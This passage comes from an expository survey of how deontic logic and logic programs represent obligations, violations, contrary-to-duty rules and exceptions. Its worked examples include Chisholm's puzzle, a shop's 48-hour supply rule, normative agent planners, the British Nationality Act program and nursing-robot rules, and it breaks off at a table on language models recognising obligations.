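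One axiom of the logic lets us derive $O\,q$ from $O\,p$ and $O(p \rightarrow q)$, so the first two formulas give $O\,\textit{tell}$. The last two give $O\,\neg\textit{tell}$. By another axiom, $O\,p$ and $O\,\neg p$ are never both true.

Rewriting the conditionals avoids the contradiction, but the new versions add nothing to the other statements. If the second statement becomes $\textit{go} \rightarrow O\,\textit{tell}$, it is true merely because Jones doesn't go, and so is any other claim about what he ought to do if he goes. If the third becomes $O(\neg\textit{go} \rightarrow \neg\textit{tell})$, it follows from $O\,\textit{go}$ alone, but so does the opposite rule, $O(\neg\textit{go} \rightarrow \textit{tell})$. Many logicians responded by introducing an operator for "q is obligatory given p" that they don't define in terms of $O$ and an ordinary "if".

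Gupta and colleagues encode the story in four lines:

```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
-go.
```

The fact that Jones doesn't go disables the first line, just as the storm disabled the shop's constraint, and it leaves the second line with no effect. The third rules out worlds in which he tells. If the programmer lets the solver choose whether he tells, the only acceptable world is the one where Jones doesn't go and doesn't tell. There is no contradiction, because the program contains no statement about what Jones ought to do.

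But the program barely expresses the duty to go. Without the fact in the last line, it accepts two worlds, one in which Jones goes and tells and one in which he does neither. The first line excludes only worlds that leave open whether he goes. If Jones instead had a duty *not* to go, the same method would give `go :- not -go, not go.`, which excludes the same worlds. Gupta and colleagues say that their program itself encodes the preference that other methods state separately, but these lines don't rank going above staying at home.

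The program also can't represent Jones behaving even worse, by staying at home and telling his neighbours he is coming, because the third line then leaves no answer set. The programmer would have to give that constraint an exception as well.

Kowalski and Satoh solve the puzzle in two ways. In the simpler version, the goals are "if Jones goes, he tells" and "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell". Of the four combinations, only doing both and doing neither satisfy these goals. The duty to go is a preference for models in which he goes, so going and telling are both obligatory. When the program is given the fact that Jones isn't going, it removes going from the assumptions. That leaves only the model in which he does neither, so not telling becomes obligatory.

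Their other version adds a separate sanction as an alternative to each norm, and models with fewer sanctions are better. Once Jones has stayed at home, the best model contains the sanction for not going. If he also tells his neighbours he is coming, the model contains the sanction for that too, so this version can represent the second breach.

| Method | Before the program knows whether Jones goes | After he stays at home | What remains of the duty to go |
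|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Two acceptable worlds, neither preferred | He doesn't tell | Nothing |
| Kowalski and Satoh, with a preference | He ought to go and tell | He ought not to tell | The preference for going |
| Kowalski and Satoh, with sanctions | He ought to go and tell | He ought not to tell | A sanction |

In both of Kowalski and Satoh's versions, once Jones stays at home, "he doesn't go" is true in every best model, so by their definition he ought not to go. They meet the same problem in an example about helping a robbery victim, where the program concludes that the robbery was obligatory. They call this result "undoubtedly unintuitive" but argue that it does no harm, because nobody has to bring about what is already true. They think logicians should study how agents satisfy obligations instead of what follows from those obligations. That answer is reasonable for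 a program that plans Jones's next step, but less satisfactory for one that has to explain to his neighbours what he did wrong.

### Why a breach is different from an exception

In another well-known puzzle, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it does have one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception and may have a fence of any colour. Painting an inland fence white improves the situation, but the fence still breaks the first rule. Hatschka and colleagues warn that a program loses part of the original obligation if it treats the rule about white fences as an exception, as if it meant "there may be a fence if it is white".

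This objection applies to Gupta and colleagues' solution of Chisholm's puzzle, in which Jones's breach of his duty disables the duty, just as an excuse would. They use the same device to disable a rule against eating with one's fingers when asparagus is served. The device suits that rule because eating asparagus by hand is not wrong, but Jones has done wrong by breaching his duty.

Hatschka and colleagues instead use *weak constraints*, which an answer set can break at a cost. The solver returns the answer sets with the lowest cost, and it considers costs at a higher level first. In their scheme, the shop's refund rule would look like this:

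```
:~ -do(supply), -o(refund). [1:2]
```

An answer set incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2 if the shop doesn't supply and has no obligation to give a refund. The program still requires agents to do whatever it lists as obligatory, so the statement that the shop ought to supply disappears after a breach. But the constraint behind that duty still adds a penalty, which distinguishes a breach from an exception.

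"General Norms as Logic Programs" tests its method on the game Pac-Man, using the logic program to filter a trained agent's moves. In one version, Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. Over 1,000 games, he ate an average of 0.002 blue ghosts and 0.043 orange ghosts per game, and he won 89.9% of the games. The duty to stop usually follows a breach, but not always, because he may eat orange ghosts once he has eaten any ghost. The results don't include a separate figure for how often he fulfilled this duty.

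*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) keeps the original duty after a breach by recording the facts assumed in deriving each obligation. For example, a manager ought to review a budget, and if she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. Given that she hasn't reviewed it, the logic derives the duty not to submit it. The duty to review still holds if no facts about what she did are assumed.

### A refund for late supply

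The shop now adopts a second norm:

> If the shop supplies an order late, it must refund the customer within 24 hours.

The program already derives a violation for each late order, and this can serve as the condition of the new norm. In the notation of Akinkunmi and Babalola, a condition is a situation with a time, so the programmer must give the lateness a name and a time:

```
enacted(refund24, 0).

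normpos(shop, obl(refund(O)), late(O), within(24), refund24) :-
    violate(shop, ship48, ack(O)).
time_s(late(O), D, D) :-
    violate(shop, ship48, ack(O)), time_s(ack(O), _, End), D = End + 48.
act(shop, refund(O), T, T) :- refunded(O, T).
```

At hour 80, the program uses the violation for order 2 to derive a duty to refund that order. The reason for the duty is the situation `late(order2)`, which the program places at hour 68, the deadline for supply. The refund window therefore runs from hour 68 to hour 92. Orders 1 and 3 have no violation, so there is no duty to refund them.

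The rules that check the 48-hour norm also check the refund norm without any changes:

| Clock | 48-hour rule for order 2 | Refund rule for order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 60 | No verdict | No duty |
| Hour 80 | Violation | Duty to refund by hour 92 |
| Hour 93, refund paid at hour 85 | Violation | Conforms |
| Hour 93, no refund | Violation | Violation |

The program must take the time of the lateness from the deadline, not the clock. If the programmer used `now(T)` instead, the window would end at hour 104 when the program ran at hour 80, and at hour 114 when it ran at hour 90. The shop could then postpone the refund forever without breaking the rule.

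The program still has exactly one answer set, even though duties and violations can now depend on each other. The duty to refund an order depends on the violation of the 48-hour rule for that order, but that violation never depends on the refund, so these dependencies do not form the kind of loop that can leave a program with no answer set.

Each violation includes the name of the norm that was broken, so only a breach of `ship48` leads to a refund. A missed refund is also a violation, so a third norm could suspend a shop that broke `refund24`. The late supply stays on record even after the shop has paid the refund.

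A logic program can easily derive a new duty from a violation, but not every formalism supports this yet. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) adds obligations to the situation calculus, a logic of how actions change the world, but leaves explicit violation statements and the duties they trigger to future work.

### Does the shop still owe the goods?

The refund norm doesn't settle whether the customer should still receive order 2. The program still derives the duty to supply it, but the window closed at hour 68, so no later delivery can fulfil that duty. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* ends an obligation in the state where the agent violates it, with a similar result. Whether the shop still owes the goods depends on the contract. If the refund covers only the delivery charge, the shop needs another norm with the same violation as its condition,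 such as a duty to supply late orders within a week. If it covers the full price, the customer probably has no further claim to the goods.

The program also gives an agent no reason to prefer delivering on time to delivering late with a refund. It lists one violation for the late delivery and none for the punctual one, but the agent needs something like Kowalski and Satoh's ordering to determine how much a violation matters.

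The refund is also easier to handle than many contrary-to-duty obligations because the shop owes it only after missing the deadline for supply, so the two duties never compete. Some logicians hoped to solve Chisholm's puzzle in this way, by saying that Jones's duty to go lasts only until he fails to go. As Gupta and colleagues point out, this doesn't help with rules that apply at the same time, such as "there must be no dogs" and "if there are dogs, there must be a warning sign".

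The program handles the cottage fence example only because it treats `fence` and `white_fence` as unrelated names. When the ban on fences is violated, the program can derive a duty to have a white fence while keeping the ban, and `pro(fence)` and `obl(white_fence)` don't conflict. If a programmer adds the seemingly sensible rule that anyone who must have a white fence must have a fence, the owner has a duty to put up a fence that the ban forbids. This is the same conflict that defeated standard deontic logic.

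## How an agent acts on the obligations it derives

The shop's program can derive that order 2 is due by hour 68 and can report a missed deadline afterwards, but it doesn't send the van. Suppose the shop has only one van and also wants to take it to a trade fair and to fetch new stock, but there is time for only two of the three trips before hour 68. The agent then has to weigh its duty against its own goals before planning what to do.

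### Ranking duties against goals

Sadri and colleagues extend the KGP (knowledge, goals and plan) model of agents. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2008) describes the full model, in which preference rules determine whether the agent next observes, plans, acts or revises its goals. The normative version adds priorities for choosing between goals the agent can't pursue together, and norms that it applies to its roles, observations and plans.

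In Sadri and colleagues' example, an agent called John has £600 and plans to upgrade his computer by buying a new one for £500. At time 11 he observes that he has received a £150 parking fine. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. From John's role as the car's owner, it derives a duty to pay the fine at time 16 and adds the payment to a separate list of social goals.
2. It finds that the payment and the purchase are incompatible, because together they cost £650.
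3. It keeps the one with the higher priority and deletes the other.
4. It makes a new plan for any goal that has lost its plan.

If the fine has priority, John gives up the new computer but still wants an upgrade, so he can plan to buy a cheaper hard disk.

The priorities determine what type of agent John is. A *socially responsible* agent ranks every duty above its own goals, while a *selfish* agent does the reverse. An *irresponsible* agent has no norms in its program, so it never derives the duty. The selfish and irresponsible agents behave differently only when John can afford both payments:

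| Type of agent | John has £600 | John has £700 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Pays the fine and looks for a cheaper upgrade | Pays the fine and buys the computer |
| Selfish | Buys the computer | Pays the fine and buys the computer |
| Irresponsible | Buys the computer | Buys the computer |

These rankings are crude enough that a responsible John would give up urgent medical treatment to pay a parking fine. Sadri and colleagues say a programmer can add conditions to the priorities, or base them on the value of each action and the sanction for each breach, but they don't work out an example.

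Another weakness is that the agent checks for incompatible goals two at a time. Any two of the shop's three trips fit before hour 68, so the agent would keep all three and probably discover that they don't all fit only when it ran out of time for one of them.

Conflicting norms can also keep an agent from learning of unrelated duties. The agent derives all its duties together, under a constraint that no act is both obligatory and forbidden at the same time. If one norm requires John to move his car at time 20 and another forbids it, the whole derivation fails and the agent keeps its old list of duties. If the fine arrived after the agent made that list, John doesn't find out that he has to pay it.

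Sadri and colleagues report no test of the normative model. They had already implemented the basic KGP model on a platform called PROSOCS, but left implementing the extended version to future work.

### Comparing whole plans

The planner in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* generates complete plans with an answer set program and gives each a score. A norm in this system has five parts. With a penalty of 10, the shop's rule would be:

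$$\langle o,\ \textit{acknowledge},\ \textit{supply},\ 48,\ 10 \rangle$$

The $o$ marks an obligation. Once the agent finishes acknowledging a payment, it must start supplying the order within 48 hours or incur a penalty of 10. If it finishes acknowledging at hour 20, it must start supplying before hour 68, and starting at exactly hour 68 is too late. A variant also requires the supply to finish before the deadline.

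The utility of a plan $\pi$ is the total value of the goals it achieves, $G_\pi$, minus the total cost of the norms it violates, $V_\pi$:

$$\text{Utility}(\pi) = \sum_{g \in G_\pi} v(g) - \sum_{n \in V_\pi} c(n)$$

Suppose the shop values the fair and the new stock at 20 each. Its main options are:

| Trips before hour 68 | Value of goals | Penalty | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch stock and deliver order 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
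| Go to the fair and deliver order 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Fetch stock and go to the fair | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The planner chooses to miss the deadline. It would choose to deliver on time if the penalty were above 20. The shop can still deliver order 2 after the fair, but the planner does not favor doing so, because it applies the same penalty whether the order arrives an hour late or never.

The published program would actually choose differently, because of a mistake in the line that adds up the goals:

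```
value(TV) :- TV = #sum{V : goal(G,V), satisfied(G)}.
```

An answer set program adds up a set, so it counts two equal values only once. With only `V` before the colon, the fair and the stock together would be worth 20 instead of 40, and missing the deadline would score 10. Writing `V,G` fixes this because the goals' names distinguish the two values. The line that adds up the penalties must include the norm's name for the same reason.

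The mistake doesn't affect the paper's example, in which an agent plans the response to an earthquake. The agent gains 25 points for running a hospital and 18 for organising a camp for survivors. It loses 5 points each time it builds a shelter within 3 time units of detecting shocks, and 10 if it fails to stop the water supply within 2 time units of detecting poison. The program finds three plans. One runs only the hospital and scores 25. Another achieves both goals but breaks the shelter rule twice, so it scores 33. The best plan achieves both without breaking a rule and scores 43. An agent that only decided whether the camp mattered more than the shelter rule could miss this plan, because the two conflict only if the agent builds too soon after detecting shocks.

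In this system, only the agent's own actions can trigger norms, so the programmer has to treat detecting poison as an action. The agent can then avoid the duty to stop the water by never testing it. Neither goal requires a test, so the planner can leave it out and still meet both. A separate duty to test the water would help, but another action would have to trigger it.

The planner also accepts only plans that achieve at least one goal. If the only achievable goal is worth 5 and every way of achieving it incurs 10 in penalties, the best plan scores −5. Doing nothing would score higher, but it doesn't count as a plan, so the agent pursues the goal and breaks the norm.

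The paper proves that the program's answer sets correspond exactly to the valid plans. The proof doesn't cover the faulty line, which only ranks those plans. The paper presents the implementation as a proof of concept. Users have to find a suitable maximum plan length by trial and error, and the program can't yet replan when something interrupts a plan.

### Restricting only part of a plan

In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues think that many agents obey norms too broadly. They say earlier designs interfere with the agent's reasoning and so limit its autonomy "more than is required by the norms alone". Their system, ν-BDI, extends the belief-desire-intention architecture, in which an agent usually chooses from a library of plans written in advance.

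In some systems, an obligation to move to a certain place can restrict an agent to plans in which every movement leads there, although the norm doesn't forbid it from also going elsewhere. Other systems respond to a prohibition by removing plans from the agent's library. Suppose a storm closes roads 3 to 7 and the shop has one delivery plan, which works for any road. If the system removes this plan because it could use a closed road, the shop can't deliver at all, even by road 8.

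In ν-BDI, the programmer can limit the prohibition to certain values:

$$F\,\textit{drive}(R) \circ \{3 \le R \le 7\}$$

$F$ means "forbidden", and the part after the circle specifies which roads the norm covers. The delivery plan stays in the library, and the agent can comply by choosing road 8.

The agent can also still choose road 5, because the system ranks the options instead of removing the forbidden ones. This answers a separate part of the complaint. Removing only the forbidden roads would restrict the agent's route no more than the norm does, but it would turn a norm the agent can break into a hard constraint.

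Meneguzzi and colleagues illustrate the ranking with a flood in area 1. The agent has one plan: isolate the area, evacuate people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuation to an unsafe area, and isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. Another norm requires the services to come from areas 2 to 4. The agent simulates six versions of the plan, adding a point for each norm fulfilled and subtracting one for each norm violated:

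| Evacuate to | Send services from | Evacuation norm | Services norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends services from area 4. In general, it also adds the value of the goals that a plan achieves. The programmer sets one weight for all fulfilled norms and another for all violated ones, so the agent treats sending an ambulance from slightly too far away as just as bad as evacuating people into danger.

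The reward for fulfilling a norm helps the agent choose between plans that end before a deadline. Suppose that at hour 30 the shop considers a plan that ends at hour 60 without a delivery. The simulation stops before the deadline at hour 68, so the plan incurs no violation. A plan that includes the delivery still scores higher because it fulfils the obligation. However, the reward could encourage the agent to take on easy duties just to fulfil them.

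Meneguzzi and colleagues tested ν-BDI on a hypothetical emergency evacuation and claim that it keeps the computation needed to reason about norms "within reasonable bounds". Limiting the computation would make the system practical, but it wouldn't show that the agent chooses the right norms to break.

Other agent programming languages have added norms. According to *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, N-2APL schedules plans by their deadlines and possible sanctions, and N-Jason can accept a new norm while it is running if the norm concerns actions it already knows. Norms in N-2APL have no triggering conditions, so someone would have to tell the agent to "supply order 2 by hour 68" instead of giving it the 48-hour rule. Agents in an older system, NoA, always comply because they have no goals of their own that could conflict with a norm.

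### What each design leaves to the agent

| Design | What can trigger a norm | What the agent chooses | How it weighs norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative KGP | Roles, observations and the agent's own plans | Which goals and duties to keep | By priority |
| Answer set planner | Actions in the plan | Any sequence of actions that achieves a goal | By the cost of each norm |
| ν-BDI | The agent's beliefs | A plan from the library and the values in it | By the number fulfilled and violated |

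The planner gives the agent the most freedom, since it can combine actions in ways nobody wrote down beforehand. In all three designs, though, a programmer sets the priorities or weights. The shop's agent chooses to miss the deadline only because a programmer valued the fair at 20 and the deadline at 10. The agent still has more autonomy than one that always complies, because the programmer doesn't have to foresee each conflict.

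### Four kinds of deliberate violation

An institution that finds a late delivery doesn't know whether the shop forgot the order, preferred the fair or had a good excuse. In their 2026 paper, Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four types:

| Type | Example | Agent's attitude | Institution's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Hides the breach and wants to avoid the fine | Imposes the sanction and checks whether its monitoring needs to improve |
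| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical care | Doesn't mind who sees and expects no fine | Records the breach but waives or reduces the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote breastfeeding and checks for cancer | Wants people to see and accepts the ban | Imposes the sanction and records the protest for a review of the rule |
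| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that he can afford the fines | Wants people to see and wants the sanction | Imposes the sanction and gives the troll no say in reforming the rule, but may review the penalty |

In the shop's program, an exception means there is no duty and so no breach. Slavkovik and colleagues instead record a justified exception as a breach and change only the sanction. They separate the norms, which determine whether a breach occurred, from the enforcement policy, which determines what to do about it. The institution can then see how often it forgives breaches.

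The institution waives a sanction only if the agent offers a justification, the available evidence doesn't contradict it, and the policy accepts it for this kind of breach. If there is no waiver, the institution checks for a valid excuse, which would make the violation unintentional, and then for signs of civil disobedience or trolling. It treats every remaining breach as a direct violation.

This default is harsh on people who broke a rule by accident but can't prove it. If the shop never received the notice of a new rule and has no evidence of this, the institution classifies the shop's mistake as deliberate.

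Trolls can also evade the classification. An explanation passes the minimum check if it is relevant, fits the agent's account of what happened and doesn't contradict reliable evidence. The owner of the speeding car could announce that he is protesting against speed limits and accepts his fine. The institution would then probably treat him as a civil disobedient and include his complaint in its review.

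Slavkovik and colleagues based their account on examples and existing literature, and ran no experiment. They argue that a toy system for a narrow domain would have taught them no more about their design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis did. That may be true of the four types, but only a test with real cases could show how often institutions would mistake one type for another.

"General Norms as Logic Programs" also describes how an agent might decide to disobey. The agent compares its options in pairs and gives each reason one weight for how strongly it supports an option and another for how strongly it counts against the alternative. An option is acceptable if the support for it at least equals the weight against it, and required if the weight against the alternative exceeds the support for that alternative.

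With the paper's made-up weights for the activists, posting publicly has 8 points of support and 3 against, so public protest is acceptable. Obeying has 4 points of support and 5 against, so it is unacceptable and protest is required. But if avoiding a ban gave obeying just one more point of support, either choice would be acceptable.

### What an agent needs to justify a breach

Suppose the van leaves with order 2 at hour 66, but the driver stops to take an injured cyclist to hospital and delivers the order at hour 70. The shop's program derives:

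```
violate(shop, ship48, ack(order2))
```

It would derive exactly the same statement if the driver had overslept. The names of the norm and the situation identify what the shop has to justify, but they don't provide a justification. The program also needs the reason, evidence for it and a policy on which reasons count:

```
waived(A, N, S) :-
    violate(A, N, S), reason(A, N, S, R),
    confirmed(R), accepted(N, R).
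sanction(A, N, S) :- violate(A, N, S), not waived(A, N, S).
```

The waiver must still name both the situation and the norm, because otherwise the rescue could excuse every late order or excuse the shop from the marketplace's rules too. The waiver leaves the violation in place, so the program still derives the duty to refund the customer.

It is harder to decide what `accepted` should contain. Slavkovik and colleagues cite the philosopher Gert, who thinks that breaking a moral norm can be justified when this is necessary to uphold another. They also cite Singh and Singh, who argue that an agent has a duty to break a norm when obeying it would damage the value the norm is meant to promote. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog refuses a command to cross the road because a car is running the red light. To justify refusing, the dog would need rules that include the reason it obeys commands,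 which is to keep its owner safe. The 48-hour rule contains no purpose, and neither the name `ship48` nor the name of the order provides one.

The agent must also show that it had no acceptable way to comply. The answer set planner suits this task because it can compare alternative plans. If the programmer adds a norm that requires drivers to help injured people, the planner can check whether any plan both rescues the cyclist and delivers on time. But the plan that misses the deadline in order to go to the fair has no such justification. Its utility of 30 means only that the shop gained more than it lost, and Slavkovik and colleagues count agents that think a sanction is worth accepting as direct violators.

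The other two designs would need to keep better records. A duty on the KGP agent's list of social goals doesn't include the name of the norm behind it, and the agent deletes the duty if its own goals take priority. ν-BDI gives each activated norm an identifier that links it to the general norm, and it records violations under that identifier, but not why the agent chose a plan that breaks the norm.

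Even with a record, an institution may not be able to check the agent's real reason. Slavkovik and colleagues say a justification must be based on the process that led to the decision, but they assume the institution doesn't know how the agent works internally. The institution can confirm with the hospital that the driver brought in a cyclist at hour 67, but it can't tell whether the shop's agent had already decided to deliver late.

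## From written principles to conditions a program can check

Before a program could apply the 48-hour rule, someone had to turn its words into conditions by deciding what "supply" meant, whether a delivery at exactly 48 hours was late, and which facts the program would need. This takes a few minutes for a one-sentence rule and much longer for a statute.

### Two months with a statute

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the work in July and August 1983 without a lawyer's help. She later helped design the normative KGP agents. The Act suited the experiment because it was fairly self-contained and free of case law at the time.

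Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled in the UK. The first version of the rule, in Prolog notation, was roughly:

```
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Y), act_in_force(Y),
    qualifying_parent(X, Y).
```

This wasn't enough for section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens later, but only if they are not already citizens under subsection (1) or (2). The program therefore had to record when someone became a citizen and under which subsection. The new head was `acquires(X, Y, sect1_1)`, meaning that X acquires citizenship on date Y under section 1(1). It contains the name of the provision behind the conclusion, much as the tokens of Akinkunmi and Babalola did 32 years later.

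Other sections required larger changes. Under section 50, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, but under section 47, parents can make a child legitimate by marrying later. A man could therefore legally become a child's father years after the birth. Sadri had to replace "z is a parent of x" with "z is a parent of x on a given date" in every rule that used it. Sergot and colleagues say the ease of such changes was "largely a matter of luck", because it depended on which predicates they had happened to choose at the start.

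The team also had to settle questions that the Act leaves open, such as the date on which a person becomes a citizen. They chose the date of birth for section 1(1), but for abandoned babies they chose the date the baby was found, because the date of birth may be unknown. They admit this is only an approximation of the Act.

### When nobody knows the parents

Section 1(2) covers a newborn baby whom somebody finds abandoned in the UK. Unless someone shows the contrary, the law treats the baby as having been born there to a qualifying parent. If a programmer uses only negation as failure and leaves out the conditions about place and date, the rule might look like this:

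```
no_qualifying_parent(X) :- not qualifying_parent(X).
acquires(X, Y, sect1_2) :-
    found_abandoned(X, Y), not no_qualifying_parent(X).
```

If nobody knows who the baby's parents are, the program can't derive that the baby has a qualifying parent. It therefore concludes that the baby has none and refuses citizenship, even though the Act requires that citizenship be granted.

With strong negation, the condition becomes `not -qualifying_parent(X)`. The baby is then a citizen unless the program can establish that neither parent qualifies. But the program still needs rules for establishing this. To show that a parent was not a citizen, it would have to rule out every route to citizenship, and Sergot and colleagues thought the Act was too large for that. Their program asks the user instead, and only once both parents have been identified.

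The formalisation also exposed a gap in the Act. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the program withdraws the baby's citizenship. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this case and thought the drafters had probably not anticipated it.

### Words the program could not define

Some parts of the Act depend on what would have happened if circumstances had been different. One clause covers a person who would have become a citizen by descent "but for his having died". The team wrote one set of rules for people who were alive when the Act took effect and another for people who had died but otherwise met the conditions. This worked, but the team had to spell out the long list of conditions that the drafters had avoided by using the phrase.

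Another problem was that the Act uses vague terms, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", without defining them. The program assumes that such conditions are met and states the assumption in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This was tolerable because the vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail, and most questions about citizenship depend on dates, places and parents.

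The team handled official discretion similarly. The Secretary of State may extend a twelve-month limit to six years in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the normal limit and another for cases where the Secretary of State has decided to extend it, so the program can apply such a decision but can't predict it.

COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, reviewed the program in 2022. Its assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, points out that only courts and tribunals can decide authoritatively what a vague term means. A user who tells the program that Peter is of good character may be wrong in law, and the program will still derive an unqualified answer from that input.

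### What counts as supplying an order

A program can use an abstract term if another rule connects the term to something observable. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C". They are qualification norms in Sergot's sense, so a rule that classifies every document with a red stamp as confidential doesn't itself forbid anyone to release one.

Grossi, Aldewereld and colleagues, in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), explain why the context matters. They consider the European data protection rules of the time and reduce them to one norm: an organisation may store only "allowed data" and may use it only in allowed ways. What counts as allowed data depends on the organisation:

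| Context | Blood type | Race |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules in general | Not allowed without special authority | Not allowed without special authority |
| Dutch police file on a suspect | Allowed if relevant | Allowed if relevant |
| Hospital record | Usually allowed | Allowed only for illnesses closely linked to race |
| Spanish transplant organisation | Allowed | Never allowed |

Suppose a software agent checks what various organisations store about its owner. It can use the same norm everywhere and change only the definitions, so it doesn't need a full model of the regulations in each place.

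The shop's 48-hour rule depends on definitions in the same way. Akinkunmi and Babalola write the required act as `supply(order)`, which repeats the verb without defining it. They have a predicate, `Type-of-Action`, for stating that an actual event is an act of a certain type, and a counts-as rule could derive such statements.

Suppose the shop now sends its parcels by courier. It acknowledges payment for order 5 at hour 100, so the deadline is hour 148. It hands the parcel to the courier at hour 140, and the customer receives it at hour 155. The shop's own terms treat the handover as supply, but the online marketplace requires receipt by the customer:

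```
event(order5, handed_over, 140).
event(order5, received, 155).

counts_as(handed_over, supply, ship48).
counts_as(received, supply, market48).

act(shop, supply(O, N), T, T) :-
    event(O, E, T), counts_as(E, supply, N).
```

Here the context is the norm itself, and each duty must include the norm's name, as in `supply(order5, market48)`. The rules that check for violations don't change. Suppose the courier also has a duty to deliver each parcel within 12 hours of collecting it, in this case by hour 152. At hour 160, the verdicts are:

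| Meaning of "supplied" | Shop | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Handed to the courier | Conforms | Violation |
| Received by the customer | Violation | Violation |

If the norm only requires handing the parcel to the courier, the shop conforms even when the courier loses it and the customer gets nothing. If the norm requires the customer to receive the parcel, the shop is responsible for a delay it may not have been able to prevent. The choice also determines whose records matter, because the shop can log a handover itself but needs the courier or the customer to report that the parcel arrived.

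An agent can misunderstand a counts-as rule even if it knows the norm. A shop that sells through the marketplace might believe that handing over the parcel is enough. Slavkovik and colleagues mention "counts-as excuses" of this kind, which concern what falls under a rule. The activists in their example of civil disobedience object to a counts-as rule. They accept that a platform may ban explicit content, but not that images of breastfeeding count as explicit.

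### Rules with "unless"

Rules for robots often need several exceptions, and the people who know what the exceptions should be are seldom programmers. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for philosophers, lawyers and other experts to write such rules in ordinary language. They call the results SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The experts start from general principles and a list of what the robot can do, then draft a rule, look for conflicts and revise it until none remain.

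The main example is a robot in a nursing home. If the user asks it to open the curtains, it should open them. If the user is undressed, it should leave them closed and explain why, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary propositional logic, which has no special operators for obligation, can represent rules of this form. The main difficulty is "unless". Reading "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" as "the robot opens the curtains if and only if the user is dressed" would mean that the robot could never open them for an undressed user, and the clause about distress would contradict the rest of the rule.

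Troquard and colleagues argue that "unless" has a weaker meaning. Someone can say that Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, and add that she may attend remotely from Rome, without contradicting themselves. The sentence therefore tells us only what happens if Ana is not in Rome. The words "in which case" add what happens if the exception applies:

$$\varphi \text{ unless } \psi \text{ in which case } \chi \;=\; (\neg\psi \rightarrow \varphi) \wedge (\psi \rightarrow \chi)$$

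Applying this definition to each exception in turn splits the curtain rule into three cases. In answer set programming, with longer names than in the paper, they become:

```
must_open(Y)    :- asks(X, Y), dressed(X).
must_open(Y)    :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), distressed(X).
must_close(Y)   :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
must_explain(Y) :- asks(X, Y), not dressed(X), not distressed(X).
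```

Here `must_close` means that the robot must not open the curtains. If an undressed and distressed user asks the robot to open them, the program derives only `must_open(curtains)`, which the robot can then pass to its planner.

The translation is mechanical, and its length grows at most with the square of the original rule's length, because each case repeats the conditions before it. But Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what follows from a set of such rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The task is much easier for a robot that has the value of every condition, since it only has to find the cases that apply.

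The logical formula and the program give different results when the robot lacks information. Suppose its camera fails, and it doesn't know whether the user is dressed or whether they are distressed. In propositional logic, it can derive neither a duty to open the curtains nor a duty to keep them closed. The program uses negation as failure, so it treats the user as undressed and calm. The robot then tells a fully dressed user that it can't open the curtains while the user is undressed. The programmer could avoid this by using strong negation and adding a rule for what the robot does when it doesn't know.

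Detecting conflicts between rules also requires an explicit constraint. Troquard and colleagues say that their translation makes it easy to check rules for consistency, but they represent the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them as two unrelated statements. If a second rule required closed curtains after dark, the program could derive both duties without contradiction. A line such as `:- must_open(Y), must_close(Y).` would expose the conflict.

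Somebody also has to decide what the words in a rule mean, because the logic doesn't define them. In the original rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains and the robot "tells" the user why it can't. An engineer has to notice that the first "tells" means "asks" and the second means "says". Somebody must also decide whether a person in a dressing gown counts as undressed, and how a robot recognises high distress.

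### Language models and the word "must"

A large language model could do some of this work by translating written norms into rules, or by checking a record of events against a written norm directly. Slavkovik and colleagues cite recent work by He and colleagues on detecting violations with language models, and consider the approach promising for institutions that must monitor many agents.

Both jobs require the model to recognise an obligation when it reads one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested this by adding "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to sentences and asking models whether each sentence was deontic, meaning that it expressed a duty. One set of about 445 sentences described people doing what their role requires, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. Another set of about the same size described everyday acts,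 such as playing with a boy's toy cars. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each model classified as deontic:

| Model | Role, without "must" etc. | Role, with | Everyday, without | Everyday, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
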